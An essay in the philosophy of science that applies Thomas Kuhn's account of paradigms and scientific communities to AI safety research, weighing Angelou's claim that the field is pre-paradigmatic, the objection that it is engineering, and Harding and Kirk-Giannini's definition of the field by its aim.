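# Is AI safety a scientific community in Kuhn's sense?

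## What Kuhn required of a scientific community

AI safety is research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers disagree about what the term covers. Some reserve it for the most extreme dangers, such as a system that escapes human control, while others apply it to nearly any harm an AI product can cause. AI alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue what people intend. The work varies widely. Some researchers prove theorems about an idealized agent that no computer could run. Others train a chatbot and then check whether it misleads its users. Still others trace the computations inside a neural network, the kind of program that learns from examples and underlies current AI systems, to try to explain its behavior.

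Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), who trained as a physicist and became a historian and philosopher of science, gave the term "scientific community" a fairly exact meaning. He used "paradigm" to mean, roughly, the commitments and model achievements that let a group of scientists do research without arguing about first principles. People who write about AI safety often borrow his terms, calling the field "pre-paradigmatic" or announcing a "paradigm shift" when one line of work overtakes another. Both claims make sense only if there is a group that has a paradigm or could develop one, and sharing a topic does not make people such a group. Seismologists, architects and insurance lawyers all work on earthquakes, but nobody expects them to share a paradigm. If AI safety is like that, it has no paradigm that could shift, and a new method may be on the rise only because new people have brought tools they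 learned elsewhere.

### The cycle of 1962

In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) traced his central idea to the academic year 1958–59, which he spent among social scientists at a research centre. He noticed that they disagreed openly about which problems and methods were legitimate. Astronomers and chemists seldom did, though he doubted that natural scientists had firmer answers. He explained the difference by arguing that natural scientists had paradigms, which he then defined as "universally recognized scientific achievements" that for a time give a community model problems and solutions.

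Kuhn used this to describe a cycle in how sciences develop. A young field begins with schools, groups that approach the same subject from incompatible starting points. Each school lays its own foundations and aims much of its writing at the other schools, so the field shows little progress. Then somebody produces an achievement striking enough to win over most researchers. The number of schools drops, usually to one, and normal science begins, in which researchers take the paradigm for granted and work on the puzzles it raises. Eventually they get a result that violates expectations, which Kuhn called an anomaly. Researchers resolve most anomalies with ordinary methods. When stubborn ones persist, researchers lose confidence in their tools, which Kuhn called a crisis, and some of them start to propose alternatives. A revolution follows if the community replaces its paradigm, in whole or in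 part, with an incompatible one.

In Kuhn's account, scientists are reluctant to accept a new paradigm. It has to resolve a recognized problem that nothing else can, and it has to promise to keep a large part of what its predecessor could do. Even then, argument cannot compel the choice, because each side reasons from its own paradigm. Kuhn concluded that there is "no standard higher than the assent of the relevant community". His account therefore depends on identifying the relevant community.

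Kuhn gave a short example in a reply to his critics, published in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (1970). Max Planck's work of 1900 introduced the quantum, the idea that energy comes in fixed portions, and this created a contradiction at the base of physics. At first many physicists tried to remove the contradiction. After 1911, and especially after Niels Bohr's quantum model of the atom in 1913, most of them turned instead to technical puzzles about atomic spectra and specific heats, where they made discoveries at an extraordinary rate until 1921. From 1922 they were stuck on three problems: the helium atom, optical dispersion and the anomalous Zeeman effect (a splitting of spectral lines in a magnetic field that the theory could not explain). They produced wilder and wilder variants of the theory and tested each one against these problems. Work on dispersion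 and the Zeeman effect then led to matrix mechanics, the first formulation of modern quantum mechanics, which ended the crisis barely three years after it had begun.

Research stayed productive for years while everyone knew about the contradiction, so unsettled foundations are weak evidence that a field lacks a paradigm. The years after 1922 were different because physicists agreed on which three results their theory had to explain and could not.

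Kuhn's cycle is a contested standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Revolutions*, it remains controversial whether any revolution in the strictly Kuhnian sense has ever taken place.

### Finding the group before the paradigm

In 1969 Kuhn wrote a Postscript for the book's second edition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* notes that he used it to clarify what he meant by a paradigm. He began by admitting that his use of the word was circular, since a paradigm is what the members of a scientific community share, and a scientific community consists of people who share a paradigm. Kuhn thought this circularity caused real difficulties. An investigator who identifies scientific communities by their shared paradigm could never discover one that had no paradigm or had two.

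Kuhn's solution was to identify the community first, without considering what its members believe, and then study how they work to learn what they share. He added that if he were rewriting the book, he would open it with the community structure of science.

In the Postscript, Kuhn defines a scientific community as the practitioners of one specialty. They have gone through similar educations and professional initiations, to a degree that Kuhn thought unparalleled in most other fields. They have studied the same technical literature and drawn broadly similar lessons from it, and the limits of that literature usually mark the limits of their subject. They see themselves, and others see them, as the people responsible for a set of goals that includes training their successors. They communicate relatively fully with one another, and their professional judgments are relatively unanimous. Communication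 with outsiders is harder, often leads to misunderstanding and, if both sides persist, may reveal disagreements that neither had suspected.

An observer can record where people studied, what they read and whom they write to without understanding their research. But this definition also includes unanimity of judgment, which a paradigm is meant to explain, so using it to decide who belongs to the community makes the reasoning circular again. It is safer to draw the community's boundary from training, reading and contact, and then test whether its members agree in their judgments.

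Communities in this sense sit inside one another. All natural scientists form the widest. Below them come the professions, such as physicists, chemists, astronomers and zoologists, and below those the major subgroups, such as organic chemists, solid-state physicists and radio astronomers. At these levels the job is simple: the subject of a person's highest degree, the societies they belong to and the journals they read will nearly always settle where they belong. The trouble starts one level further down. Kuhn's example was the phage group, biologists who studied the viruses that infect bacteria, and he asked how anyone could have identified them before they became famous. He proposed four kinds of trace:

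- attendance at special conferences
- the circulation of draft manuscripts and proofs before publication
- correspondence and other informal contact
- the links among citations

Kuhn expected searches of this kind to typically find communities of perhaps a hundred people, occasionally far fewer. Scientists, particularly able ones, would often belong to several. He saw these small groups as the units that produce and validate scientific knowledge.

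Kuhn also retracted an assumption in the 1962 text. He had written as though "physical optics", "electricity" and "heat" must name communities because they name subjects, but historians had told him otherwise. There was no physics community until the middle of the nineteenth century, when parts of two older communities, mathematics and natural philosophy, merged. Heat for long periods belonged to no single community. A paradigm therefore governs first "not a subject matter but rather a group of practitioners", and any study of a paradigm has to begin by identifying that group.

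Kuhn immediately used this correction against his critics. In Lakatos and Musgrave, the philosopher John Watkins recalled Karl Popper's objection that nobody from the earliest Greek philosophers to the present day had settled whether matter was atomic or continuous, so the field seemed to have no paradigm. Kuhn accepted the history but denied that it counted against him. He answered that until about 1920 theories of matter were no community's own subject. Many specialties used them as tools, and different specialties chose different ones. His answer is persuasive for theories of matter, but the same argument could rescue any claim of consensus by redrawing the group to exclude the dissenters. Only independent evidence about who belonged can guard against this, which is why the order of investigation matters so much.

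The same correction means that an episode is revolutionary only relative to a particular community. The discovery of oxygen upset chemistry, but for most mathematical astronomers oxygen was one more gas. Similarly, Kuhn wrote that astronomers could simply add X-rays to what they knew, while for physicists who worked with cathode-ray tubes, X-rays violated one paradigm as they created another. In the Postscript, he allowed for revolutions in communities of fewer than twenty-five people, which nobody else need notice. He added that a crisis may come from outside a community, when one specialty adopts an instrument or a law that another has developed.

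In his reply in Lakatos and Musgrave, Kuhn also held that science is the only activity in which each community is its own exclusive audience and judge. In 1962 he had already named the ban on appeals to heads of state or the general public in scientific matters as one of the strongest unwritten rules of scientific life. AI safety researchers address governments, companies and the public all the time, but this does not by itself break the rule, which concerns who decides whether a piece of research has solved its problem.

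### What the members share

After identifying a group, the investigator asks what its members share that would explain why they communicate fully and make similar judgments. Kuhn's first answer was "a paradigm", but the term had become hard to use because he had meant so many different things by it. Masterman, a friendly critic, listed these meanings in *The Nature of a Paradigm* (1970). Kuhn put her count at twenty-two or more. Okunauskas (2015), in *Thomo S. Kuhno mokslo paradigmų klasifikacija pagal Margaret Masterman interpretaciją*, gives it as at least twenty-one and reports that she saw sociological, constructed and metaphysical sides to the notion.

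Kuhn attributed most of these variations to loose writing, which left two uses. In the wide sense, a paradigm is everything a community is committed to, and Kuhn coined the term "disciplinary matrix" for it. In the narrow sense, it is a concrete solved problem on which people model new solutions. He called this an "exemplar". Exemplars are one part of the disciplinary matrix. He described three other parts and did not claim that the list was complete.

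*Symbolic generalizations* are expressions that members use without dissent and can readily put into logical or mathematical form, such as Newton's second law, *f* = *ma*, or Ohm's law, *I* = *V*/*R*. They let a group apply mathematics to its puzzles. Many of them work partly as laws and partly as definitions. Physicists easily accepted the Joule–Lenz law, *H* = *RI*², which stated something new about heat, current and resistance, all of which they already had concepts for. Ohm's law required them to change what they meant by "current" and "resistance", and many resisted it. Scientists can correct a law piece by piece, but they have to either keep or drop a definition. Kuhn suspected that every revolution involves giving up some generalization that had served partly as a definition.

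*Models* are shared beliefs about what things are, or what they can be treated as being like. The belief that heat is the kinetic energy of a body's parts is of the first, stronger kind. The second kind is a working analogy, such as treating the molecules of a gas as tiny billiard balls in random motion. Models help determine what a group will accept as an explanation and which unsolved puzzles it thinks are important, but members need not share them. Chemists in the first half of the nineteenth century all used the laws of constant and multiple proportion, which they owed to John Dalton's atomic theory, but they still disputed, sometimes vehemently, whether atoms existed.

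*Values* are the standards by which members judge work: predictions should be accurate and preferably quantitative, and theories should be simple, self-consistent and compatible with other accepted theories. (Kuhn later listed five values for choosing between theories.) Different communities share values more widely than any other part of the matrix, and values do much to make natural scientists feel that they belong together. But individuals apply them differently. Einstein found the inconsistency of the old quantum theory unbearable, while Bohr expected it to be resolved. Kuhn did not regard such differences as a defect, because research would stop if every physicist treated every anomaly as a crisis, and there would be no revolutions if none ever did. Members of one community can therefore disagree about which approach looks promising.

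*Exemplars* are the solved problems that students meet in laboratories, in examinations and at the ends of textbook chapters, together with some of the technical solutions they later find in journals. Physicists all begin with the inclined plane, the conical pendulum and the orbits of the planets. Kuhn's point was that such exercises do more than give practice in a theory the student already knows. Newton's second law is really a sketch of a law, which takes a new form in each situation. For a body in free fall it becomes

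$$mg = m\frac{d^2s}{dt^2},$$

and for a simple pendulum

$$mg\sin\theta = -ml\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2}.$$

A student who can recite *f* = *ma* still has to learn to identify the forces, masses and accelerations in a given situation, and learns this by working problems until they can see how a new problem resembles ones they have solved.

Shared slogans therefore show very little about what a group has in common. Kuhn imagined a sociologist who observes that everyone in a group says *f* = *ma* and nobody objects. The sociologist has not yet learned what the members mean by it, or whether they would apply it in the same way. Exemplars also distinguish neighbouring specialties better than anything else does. Solid-state physicists and field theorists both use the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but they share only its elementary applications. Similarly, people who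 agree that AI systems should do what their users intend may have almost nothing in common as researchers. To find out, one would have to know which solved problems each of them learned from.

### Does a mature field have only one paradigm?

In the 1962 book, Kuhn claimed that a field matures when it acquires its first paradigm, though he conceded in the preface that each of the early schools has "something much like a paradigm". He gave up the original claim in the Postscript, where he wrote that the members of every scientific community, including the early schools, share the sorts of things he had called a paradigm. On this view, maturity changes the kind of paradigm a community has. A mature field's paradigm identifies challenging puzzles, supplies clues to their solution and guarantees that a really clever practitioner will succeed. Kuhn remarked that only people who had taken comfort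 from finding paradigms in their own field would feel the loss of the original claim.

Much casual use of Kuhn's terms conflicts with his revised account. In that account, a field is "pre-paradigmatic" when several schools compete and none has an achievement that all of them accept as a model, though researchers in the field may still share commitments. Finding that a group of researchers has a paradigm no longer shows that their field is mature.

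In his reply in Lakatos and Musgrave, Kuhn gave four conditions for a scientific field. First, it must make concrete predictions about some range of phenomena. Second, those predictions must succeed consistently for some interesting part of that range. Third, the techniques of prediction must rest on a theory that justifies them, explains why their success is limited and suggests how to improve them. Fourth, improving them must be hard enough to demand great talent. Ptolemy's earth-centred astronomy met the standard of consistent success because it always placed the planets within known limits of error. Apart from a few exceptions such as the tides, astrologers could not say in advance which of their predictions would come true, so astrology did not meet that standard.

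These conditions fit AI safety awkwardly, because Kuhn confined them to fields that aim to explain natural phenomena in detail. Much of AI safety aims to build or prevent something, as engineering and public health do. If AI safety fails to meet the conditions, it might be immature, or it might be a different sort of field. Kuhn also warned that a field can't speed up its move to maturity by legislating agreement on fundamentals, and he thought it had to wait.

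In her chapter in Lakatos and Musgrave, Masterman had argued that Kuhn's account of an early stage treated quite different situations as one, and she named them separately. *Non-paradigm science* is the very beginning, when all facts seem equally relevant, every investigator starts from scratch, and the activity is hard to tell from philosophy. *Multiple-paradigm science* has too many paradigms. Each technique defines a small subfield in which researchers solve puzzles and make progress, sometimes with quite advanced technology. But the subfields are narrower than the subject people care about, and their working definitions clash, so the debate over fundamentals continues and the field makes no long-run progress. She placed the psychological, social and information sciences of her day in this state. This state ends when somebody finds a deeper, if cruder, paradigm that absorbs its rivals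 or makes them collapse. *Dual-paradigm science* is the contest between two candidates just before a revolution.

Masterman thought that multiple-paradigm science is full science by Kuhn's own criteria, provided that each subfield is treated as a separate field. She acknowledged a weakness in this view, which is that people can tell a new line of research from the beginning of a new science only in hindsight. She also described a false version of normal science, in which researchers follow fashion and imitate one another without having examined whether their model fits the problem. She thought the newer sciences were prone to this, especially where computers could make the work look more efficient than it was. A steady output of similar papers is therefore poor evidence of a working paradigm.

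Her analysis leaves open whether having several paradigms is always a sign of immaturity. Watkins held that Kuhn's concept allows only one paradigm at a time, because a scientist under the sway of one cannot seriously entertain a rival. Paul Feyerabend, another contributor to Lakatos and Musgrave, pointed out that physics in the mid-nineteenth century had at least three incompatible paradigms: the mechanical world-view, a theory of heat that did without mechanical models, and the electrodynamics of Faraday and Maxwell. These paradigms also interacted, and conflicts between Maxwell's theory and Newton's mechanics produced the problems that led to special relativity. Kuhn replied, as he had about theories of matter, that different specialties had chosen different tools and that each could still have been doing normal science. This is plausible, but it preserves the single paradigm only within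 each specialty and concedes that a discipline as mature as physics can contain several.

Kiasari (2025), in *Are Programming Paradigms Paradigms?*, takes the complaint further. Kuhn says that rival schools are far rarer in science than elsewhere and that their competition usually ends quickly, but he never says how rare or how quickly. To Kiasari this looks like the "true Scotsman" fallacy, in which a speaker dismisses each counterexample as not a genuine case. Kiasari's present-day counterexample is the dispute in deep learning between researchers who trust in larger models and those who want to build more structure into them. The charge of circularity is somewhat unfair, because Kiasari treats the passage about rival schools as part of the 1962 argument. Kuhn wrote it in 1969, in the same pages where he explained how to identify a community without looking at its paradigm. The rest of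 the criticism stands. Kuhn's reason for agreement was that people who can take their theory for granted are free to explore nature in much greater depth. This explains why a working group benefits from having one paradigm, but it does not show that a mature field has room for only one such group. Kuhn himself allowed that two paradigms could, rarely, coexist peacefully. He also observed that science grows in breadth mainly by multiplying its specialties, an idea he developed late in his career as part of what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas S. Kuhn (1922—1996)* calls an evolutionary philosophy of science.

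### Four possible answers for AI safety

Kuhn's method is to identify the group first and then look for the commitments its members share. A study of AI safety that follows this order could reach any of four answers.

| Answer | Evidence about contact and training | Evidence about commitments |
|---|---|---|
| One community with one matrix | Dense ties across the whole field; newcomers everywhere have similar training and reading | The same exemplars in use throughout; general agreement on what counts as a solved problem |
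| Several communities, each with its own matrix | Dense clusters with few links between them; separate venues and routes of entry | Agreement inside each cluster, different exemplars across clusters, frequent misunderstanding between them |
| A socially connected group without a shared matrix | People meet, correspond, read and fund one another | No common exemplars; close colleagues judge the same work by different standards |
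| A shared subject matter only | Thin ties; researchers train, publish and find their readers in other disciplines | Each researcher applies the standards of a home discipline |

The answers can hold at different levels at once. Chemists are a community, and so are protein chemists. AI safety might likewise be a loose profession whose members recognize one another, while the exemplars that guide research belong to specialties of a hundred people or so. Anyone who says that "the field" has or lacks a paradigm should say which level they mean.

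Co-authorship records can show whether the field is one cluster, several clusters or a scatter, but they cannot distinguish a community with one matrix from a circle of acquaintances without one. People may share an office, a funder and a mailing list and still have no solved problem in common. Opinion surveys mislead in both directions. Agreement that AI is dangerous, or that research ought to make it safer, is weak evidence of a single community because it resembles what Kuhn called a value (he gave as an example the belief that science should be socially useful), and values are what different communities most often share. Disagreement about which approach will work is equally weak evidence of separate communities, since members of the same community can disagree about this, as Einstein and Bohr did.

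A tight cluster of researchers need not belong to AI safety. Suppose its members took their doctorates in machine learning (the study of programs that learn from data), publish at general machine-learning conferences and care most about what reviewers there think. They then form a community, but it is a machine-learning specialty that works on safety problems, and a change in its methods is part of the history of machine learning. It would count as an AI safety community if its members trained their own successors, read their own literature and decided among themselves whether a result was good.

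The two cases hardest to tell apart are a single community with one disciplinary matrix and a connected group without one. Only how their members handle actual research can distinguish them. One test would be to give the same result to researchers from different parts of the field, ask each whether it solves the problem it was meant to solve, and then ask which earlier work they compared it with.

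## Conceptual arguments: is the field pre-paradigmatic, and does the label fit?

Much of the debate about AI safety's status rests on definitions and historical comparisons, with no data on who works with whom. Computer scientists had a similar debate about AI as a whole in the 1980s. In *Does AI have a methodology different from Software Engineering?* (1986), Partridge and Wilks asked whether AI was a pre-paradigm science, a normal one or one in crisis. They found normal work in the simple expert systems (programs that apply a human specialist's rules) that companies were producing. They also found an odd sort of crisis, caused by doubts about foundations rather than a failed prediction. In their view, AI researchers naturally worked by running a program, understanding what it did, debugging it, editing it and starting again. But many academics were trying to meet the standard of software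 engineering, in which a complete specification comes first, ideally with a proof that the program satisfies it. Partridge and Wilks took the lack of a failed prediction as a sign that AI was engineering. They still used Kuhn, assuming that similar social descriptions would fit an engineering field.

In *What kind of field is AI?*, Bundy (1990) reports that when he was programme chairman of a major AI conference, referees gave conflicting recommendations on more than half of the papers. Differences in strictness could not explain this, since referees who were harsher on one kind of paper were more lenient on another. Bundy concluded that they were applying different criteria because the name "AI" covered three enterprises. Applied AI builds products, cognitive science models minds, and what he called basic AI develops computational techniques and works out their properties. He regarded basic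 AI as an engineering science and proposed that referees judge it by clarity, power, parsimony, completeness and correctness. He derived these criteria by inverting common complaints, because people who disagreed about the virtues of a piece of work often agreed about its faults.

The referees may have disagreed because AI was immature and had no settled standards or, as Bundy thought, because one label covered several fields with different standards. The same ambiguity affects arguments about AI safety.

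### What "pre-paradigmatic" means in use

People who call AI safety pre-paradigmatic may be making any of three claims, which need different evidence.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| The field has no paradigm | A group of safety researchers who learned from the same solved problems and agree on when they have solved a new one |
| The field has no good paradigm | Evidence that a group's methods work on the systems that everyone is worried about |
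| The field has no consensus | An achievement that rival groups all accept as a model |

The third claim is closest to Kuhn's usage and seems to be the most common. The glossary entry *Pre-paradigmatic* applies the term to AI alignment, and especially to agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized agents. According to the entry, researchers there have no generally agreed concepts, theories or methods, but they agree on a cluster of problems. *A newcomer's guide to the technical AI safety field* takes its definition of the term from the American Psychological Association, an apt source because Masterman counted psychology among the sciences with too many paradigms.

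According to *Disagreements about alignment*, an essay on how the field might settle its disputes, calling alignment pre-paradigmatic also suggests that it will one day have a clear paradigm and that its core disagreements will be resolved. The essay drops the word "paradigmatic" because it implies a narrower and more rigid framework than the field should want. The goal it proposes is for researchers to agree on whether a line of research would help if it succeeded, even if they disagree about which line is most promising.

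In a public dialogue about the future of alignment research, one participant remarked that most people who use the word "pre-paradigmatic" don't seem to have read Kuhn. This was an impression, and nobody has counted, but it would explain why speakers so easily confuse using the wrong methods with lacking a paradigm. For example, someone may call the field pre-paradigmatic because they think experiments on current models will teach us nothing about much more powerful ones. Even if that is true, the experimenters may have a paradigm in Kuhn's sense, as the early quantum physicists did despite the contradiction in its foundations.

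Whether work counts as paradigmatic also depends on which group is judging it. Many machine-learning researchers once saw research on biased training data as a strange and even career-ending choice, but later came to respect it. Agent foundations has never gained that respect from machine-learning researchers, but the people who work on it may share problems and standards. Kuhn accepted in 1969 that even the early schools have paradigms of a sort, so the claim that AI safety has no paradigm at all is the hardest of the three to defend.

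### The case for the label

Eleni Angelou has made the most systematic case that AI safety is pre-paradigmatic. She first set it out in 2022 and returned to the subject in a chapter of Gouveia's collection *Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Angelou thinks researchers must reach normal science before they can solve the alignment problem, and she gives three reasons for thinking they have not done so.

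Angelou's first reason is that researchers share no concepts, rules or methods, so every proposal looks about as promising as any other. She distinguishes three main directions: assistance games, agent foundations and prosaic alignment. Researchers working on assistance games study machines that start out unsure of what a person wants and learn it while helping. Those working on prosaic alignment try to align systems built with existing machine-learning methods. She doubts that any of the three would qualify as a paradigm by itself.

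This shows a lack of consensus, but only among the directions she selected. All three of her examples of prosaic alignment are theoretical proposals by Paul Christiano, alone or with colleagues. She acknowledges that her classification is incomplete, and the omissions matter because a survey of the field that began with experiments on how models fail, or with attempts to explain their internal computations, would have included more people who share techniques.

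Angelou's second reason is that researchers say they are confused. Her example is John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose research plan begins by sorting out basic confusions about agency. This is good evidence about Wentworth's own line of work, which studies the concept of an agent, but weaker evidence about work such as testing whether a chatbot gives out dangerous instructions, which can progress without a theory of agency.

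Her third reason is that in 2022 AI safety had no settled journals, regular conferences or professorships, though Stanford had started to offer courses. Kuhn wrote that groups have usually founded specialist journals and societies, and claimed a place in the curriculum, when they first accepted a single paradigm. Angelou also cited an estimate that about 400 people worked directly on AI safety, some of whom were not doing strictly scientific work.

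Institutions are a sign of a paradigm but do not create one. Angelou herself points out that people can form a group and follow shared norms without a scientific paradigm. Kuhn also expected a specialist community to have perhaps a hundred members, so 400 people could make up several communities. Angelou treats AI safety as one field and asks what stage it has reached, but under Kuhn's revised method she would first ask whether the 400 people formed one group.

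The more useful part of her argument is a list of what a paradigm would do for AI safety. It would:

1. prepare students to become researchers and members of the community
2. pick out the facts that are worth establishing more precisely
3. define the problems
4. offer criteria for choosing among them
5. guarantee that stable solutions exist
6. provide methods and standards for solutions
7. aim at quantitative laws
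8. make predictions
9. explain phenomena satisfactorily

One can ask whether any given group of researchers has something that does each of these jobs. The last three fit natural science better than a field that wants to prevent harm. The fifth is the most demanding. Nobody can guarantee that there is a way to keep a far more capable system under control, but researchers can construct smaller puzzles whose answers they can check. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, describe an example called sandwiching, which tests methods for supervising a model that knows more than its supervisor. Researchers choose a subject in which the model does better than the supervisor but worse than an expert. The supervisor tries to get good answers from the model, and the expert then judges them. Such a puzzle could serve as an exemplar for people who study supervision, though they would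 still have to hope that a method that works there also works where no expert exists.

Angelou compares alignment research with alchemy. The alchemists shared some aims, such as turning base metals into gold and finding a source of lasting youth, but were deeply confused about how to achieve them. Alignment researchers likewise want something that does not yet exist and that would change human life. Angelou does not think that alignment is mystical, and she admits that nobody can just copy the steps by which alchemy became chemistry. Still, she suggests that finding its equivalent of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning materials released, would be progress for the field, because it might bring the field closer to its equivalent of oxygen, which replaced phlogiston in explaining combustion.

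The comparison has a limit that Angelou does not discuss. Chemistry became a successful science without achieving the alchemists' aims, such as making gold. Alignment researchers can't change their aim in the same way. If they developed an excellent theory of neural networks and stopped asking how to make AI systems do what people intend, they would have founded a science but left the alignment problem unsolved.

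### Explaining an approach or solving a problem

Because a pre-paradigmatic field has no shared frames, or ways of setting up its problems, Wentworth advises researchers to put a lot of effort into explaining their frames, tools, agendas and strategies. He thinks a field needs this kind of discussion before it can arrive at a paradigm.

Critics inside the field believe this misreads Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn wrote that paradigms gain their status by doing better than their competitors at solving a few problems that practitioners have come to regard as acute. On this reading, researchers should find out which problems other camps consider important, then use their own approach to solve one of them. If the result impresses members of those camps, they have a reason to adopt at least part of the new approach. Researchers do not have to explain their frame to everyone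 else, and the field does not have to settle on an average of all the frames.

Kuhn's text supports the critics, and so does his account of exemplars. But the critics' advice works only if the camps can agree on what would count as a solution. Suppose a theorist believes that small models reveal nothing about the dangers of very capable ones. An experimenter who makes a small model perfectly obedient will not impress that theorist, and the two would have to discuss why before either could choose a better problem. So the camps need some of the kind of explanation Wentworth recommends, though its purpose would be to find a problem whose solution both sides would recognize. Quantum physicists had three such problems in 1922, but the participants in this debate have not offered a comparable list for AI safety.

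### The objection that AI safety is engineering

Another objection is that Kuhn's scheme was never meant for a field like AI safety. Kuhn wrote mainly about sciences that try to discover how the world works, whereas AI safety tries to produce something, ultimately a very powerful AI system that is good for humanity. Physicists without a shared paradigm can disagree about what counts as progress or as an explanation. According to the objection, people in AI safety largely agree on their goals and are confused about how to achieve them, so they need a paradigm less.

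Partridge's *Is AI special in regard to its methodology?* (online edition 2010) recounts similar views about AI as a whole from the computer scientists Roger Needham and Karen Sparck Jones. Needham compared AI with chemical engineering, found no real difference and concluded that researchers should stop worrying about foundations. Sparck Jones asked in what sense AI programs are experiments, and thought it was right to interpret the work as a kind of engineering.

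People who make the objection about AI safety add further reasons:

- Kuhn's ideas have little clear empirical support beyond his own case studies. A study that defined "paradigm" and "normal science" precisely and tested them on data since the 1960s could change the critics' minds.
- Physicists have often found a concept, such as temperature, in terms of which the world follows simple laws. Artificial agents will probably be messier, more like the subject matter of biology, so researchers may understand them in outline long before they know the exact mechanisms.
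- For most of the field's history there were no capable artificial agents to study, and theories of agency could not make testable predictions. Attempts to explain the internal computations of existing models may therefore suit Kuhn's account better than alignment as a whole does.

The last of these reasons has weakened, because researchers now have agents to test. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention early benchmarks for abilities associated with agency. The comparison with biology also does little to support the objection. Biologists have had communities with shared problems and techniques without anything like Newton's laws, and Kuhn's own example of a small community was the phage group.

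The claim about ends also overlooks disagreement. Nearly everyone can agree that AI should be good for humanity, but such a general slogan reveals little about a group until its members apply it. Some researchers worry mainly about human extinction, and others about discrimination and surveillance. Even those who want AI to do what people intend have to decide which people and which intentions. These disagreements are about what to build, so a better method of building it would not settle them.

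Engineers have communities too. Wernick and Hall, in *Can Thomas Kuhn's Paradigms Help Us Understand Software Engineering?*, apply Kuhn's idea of a disciplinary matrix to an engineering field. Bundy's criteria for basic AI assumed that referees could learn to roughly agree on which techniques were clear or powerful. Neither a disciplinary matrix nor this kind of shared judgment requires a law of nature, so the engineering objection leaves open whether AI safety researchers form a community in this broader sense.

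The objection does undermine Angelou's thesis that solving the alignment problem requires normal science. Engineers built working steam engines before anyone formulated thermodynamics, and safety researchers might likewise find techniques that work before they have a theory to explain them. But engineers could run an engine, watch it fail and build a better one. *Disagreements about alignment* argues that alignment researchers may not be able to do this with the systems that matter most, because they might have to succeed on the first attempt. Researchers who accept this need grounds for trusting a method before they use it on those systems, and they disagree about what those grounds could be.

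### One paradigm or a frame for several

The essay contrasts alignment with ordinary science, in which rival theories predict different results and experiments gradually eliminate some of them. The rival approaches to alignment differ most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the essay defines as systems at least as capable as humans across a range of domains. Nobody had such a system to test when the essay appeared. An extreme optimist could hold that a method that aligns weaker systems will also align AGI, while an extreme pessimist could hold that success with weaker systems provides no information about AGI. Most researchers fall somewhere in between, but an optimist could announce a solution based on experiments that a pessimist considers irrelevant.

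The essay describes ordinary science more simply than Kuhn did, since he denied that evidence alone can compel a choice between paradigms. Even so, its argument is the best conceptual reason for thinking that AI safety contains distinct schools. These researchers disagree about what could show that an approach works, which members of Kuhn's scientific communities normally agree about. The disagreement should narrow as experiments reach more capable systems, though a determined pessimist can always argue that the danger will come with the next system.

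Adam Shimi, whose work the essay discusses, thinks alignment needs more than the usual methods of science. He calls an agreed way of producing knowledge an epistemic strategy. Mathematicians rely on proof, and scientists make models, derive predictions and test them. Alignment researchers use several strategies, such as proving what kinds of agents a selection process will favor. But the essay argues that researchers can follow a strategy for years without learning whether it is valid. For example, they might prove theorems about an idealized environment that do not hold in the real world. The essay therefore recommends that they state their assumptions more clearly and invite others to attack them.

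A related proposal would replace the search for a single paradigm with a frame that has room for several. It is motivated by the fact that readers of alignment research often have to look at the author's name to guess which school a new piece belongs to, whereas a trained reader in complexity theory, the study of how hard computational problems are, can tell what kind of result a paper contains without knowing who wrote it. The proposal reduces the whole problem to the phrase "make AIs well-behaved" and divides research into three parts: predicting what sort of AI systems people will build, working out what "well-behaved" should mean, and looking for a solution based on provisional answers to those two questions.

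On this view, a field could acquire a single paradigm in two ways, and both are bad for alignment. Researchers could agree to study one fundamental concept, such as agency, hoping that fully understanding it would make the solution obvious. But a field's first paradigm is rarely suited to the questions that later paradigms treat as fundamental, and replacing paradigms takes decades at best, which may be too long if powerful AI arrives soon. Alternatively, researchers could fix their assumptions about what AI will look like and how it should behave, then try to solve the problem under those assumptions. This would give them well-defined puzzles, but they know too little to choose the assumptions well and might make steady progress on the wrong problem.

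Two replies weaken the proposal. First, hardly anyone was publicly demanding a single paradigm. People mostly complained that the lack of one was confusing, and the proposal's author conceded that he had met the demand only in private conversations. Second, offering researchers a frame for how their paradigms fit together is itself an attempt to make the field more paradigmatic. The author accepted this too, and said he had meant to suggest the right way to do it.

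He may have conceded too much. The frame would help a reader classify a paper and see which assumptions two rival proposals share, but classifying rival approaches does not make their supporters agree, and the frame contains no solved problem for researchers to imitate. The frame's parts also depend on one another. Inner alignment, the question of whether a trained model ends up pursuing the goal its developers trained it for, makes sense only if developers produce AI by training. A researcher who assumes some other kind of AI has no reason to ask that question. Some research, such as Wentworth's work on abstraction, fits none of the three parts.

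### Defining the field by its aim

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini instead ask which research should count as AI safety. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a project belongs to the field if and only if it aims to prevent or lessen harm from building and using AI systems. This covers research on runaway AI agents, as well as much research on bias, misinformation and privacy. It excludes projects with other ethical aims, such as seeking justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed or using AI to create new forms of political representation.

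Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare the Safety Conception with two narrower ones. The Catastrophic Conception restricts the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception makes AI safety a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards in a system, estimates how likely they are and recommends ways to reduce the risk. They object that both exclude work that people already regard as central. The Catastrophic Conception, for instance, leaves out research on making models robust to attack, which applies to present systems as much as to future ones, and the Engineering Conception leaves out philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents would seek power.

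They also argue that the Safety Conception would do more to reduce harm, because it would let a research community set priorities by merit. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the community would automatically give present harms lower priority, even where work on them could help with larger dangers. For example, language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what their training data contains. The authors want researchers on social and catastrophic harms to share venues, and companies to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

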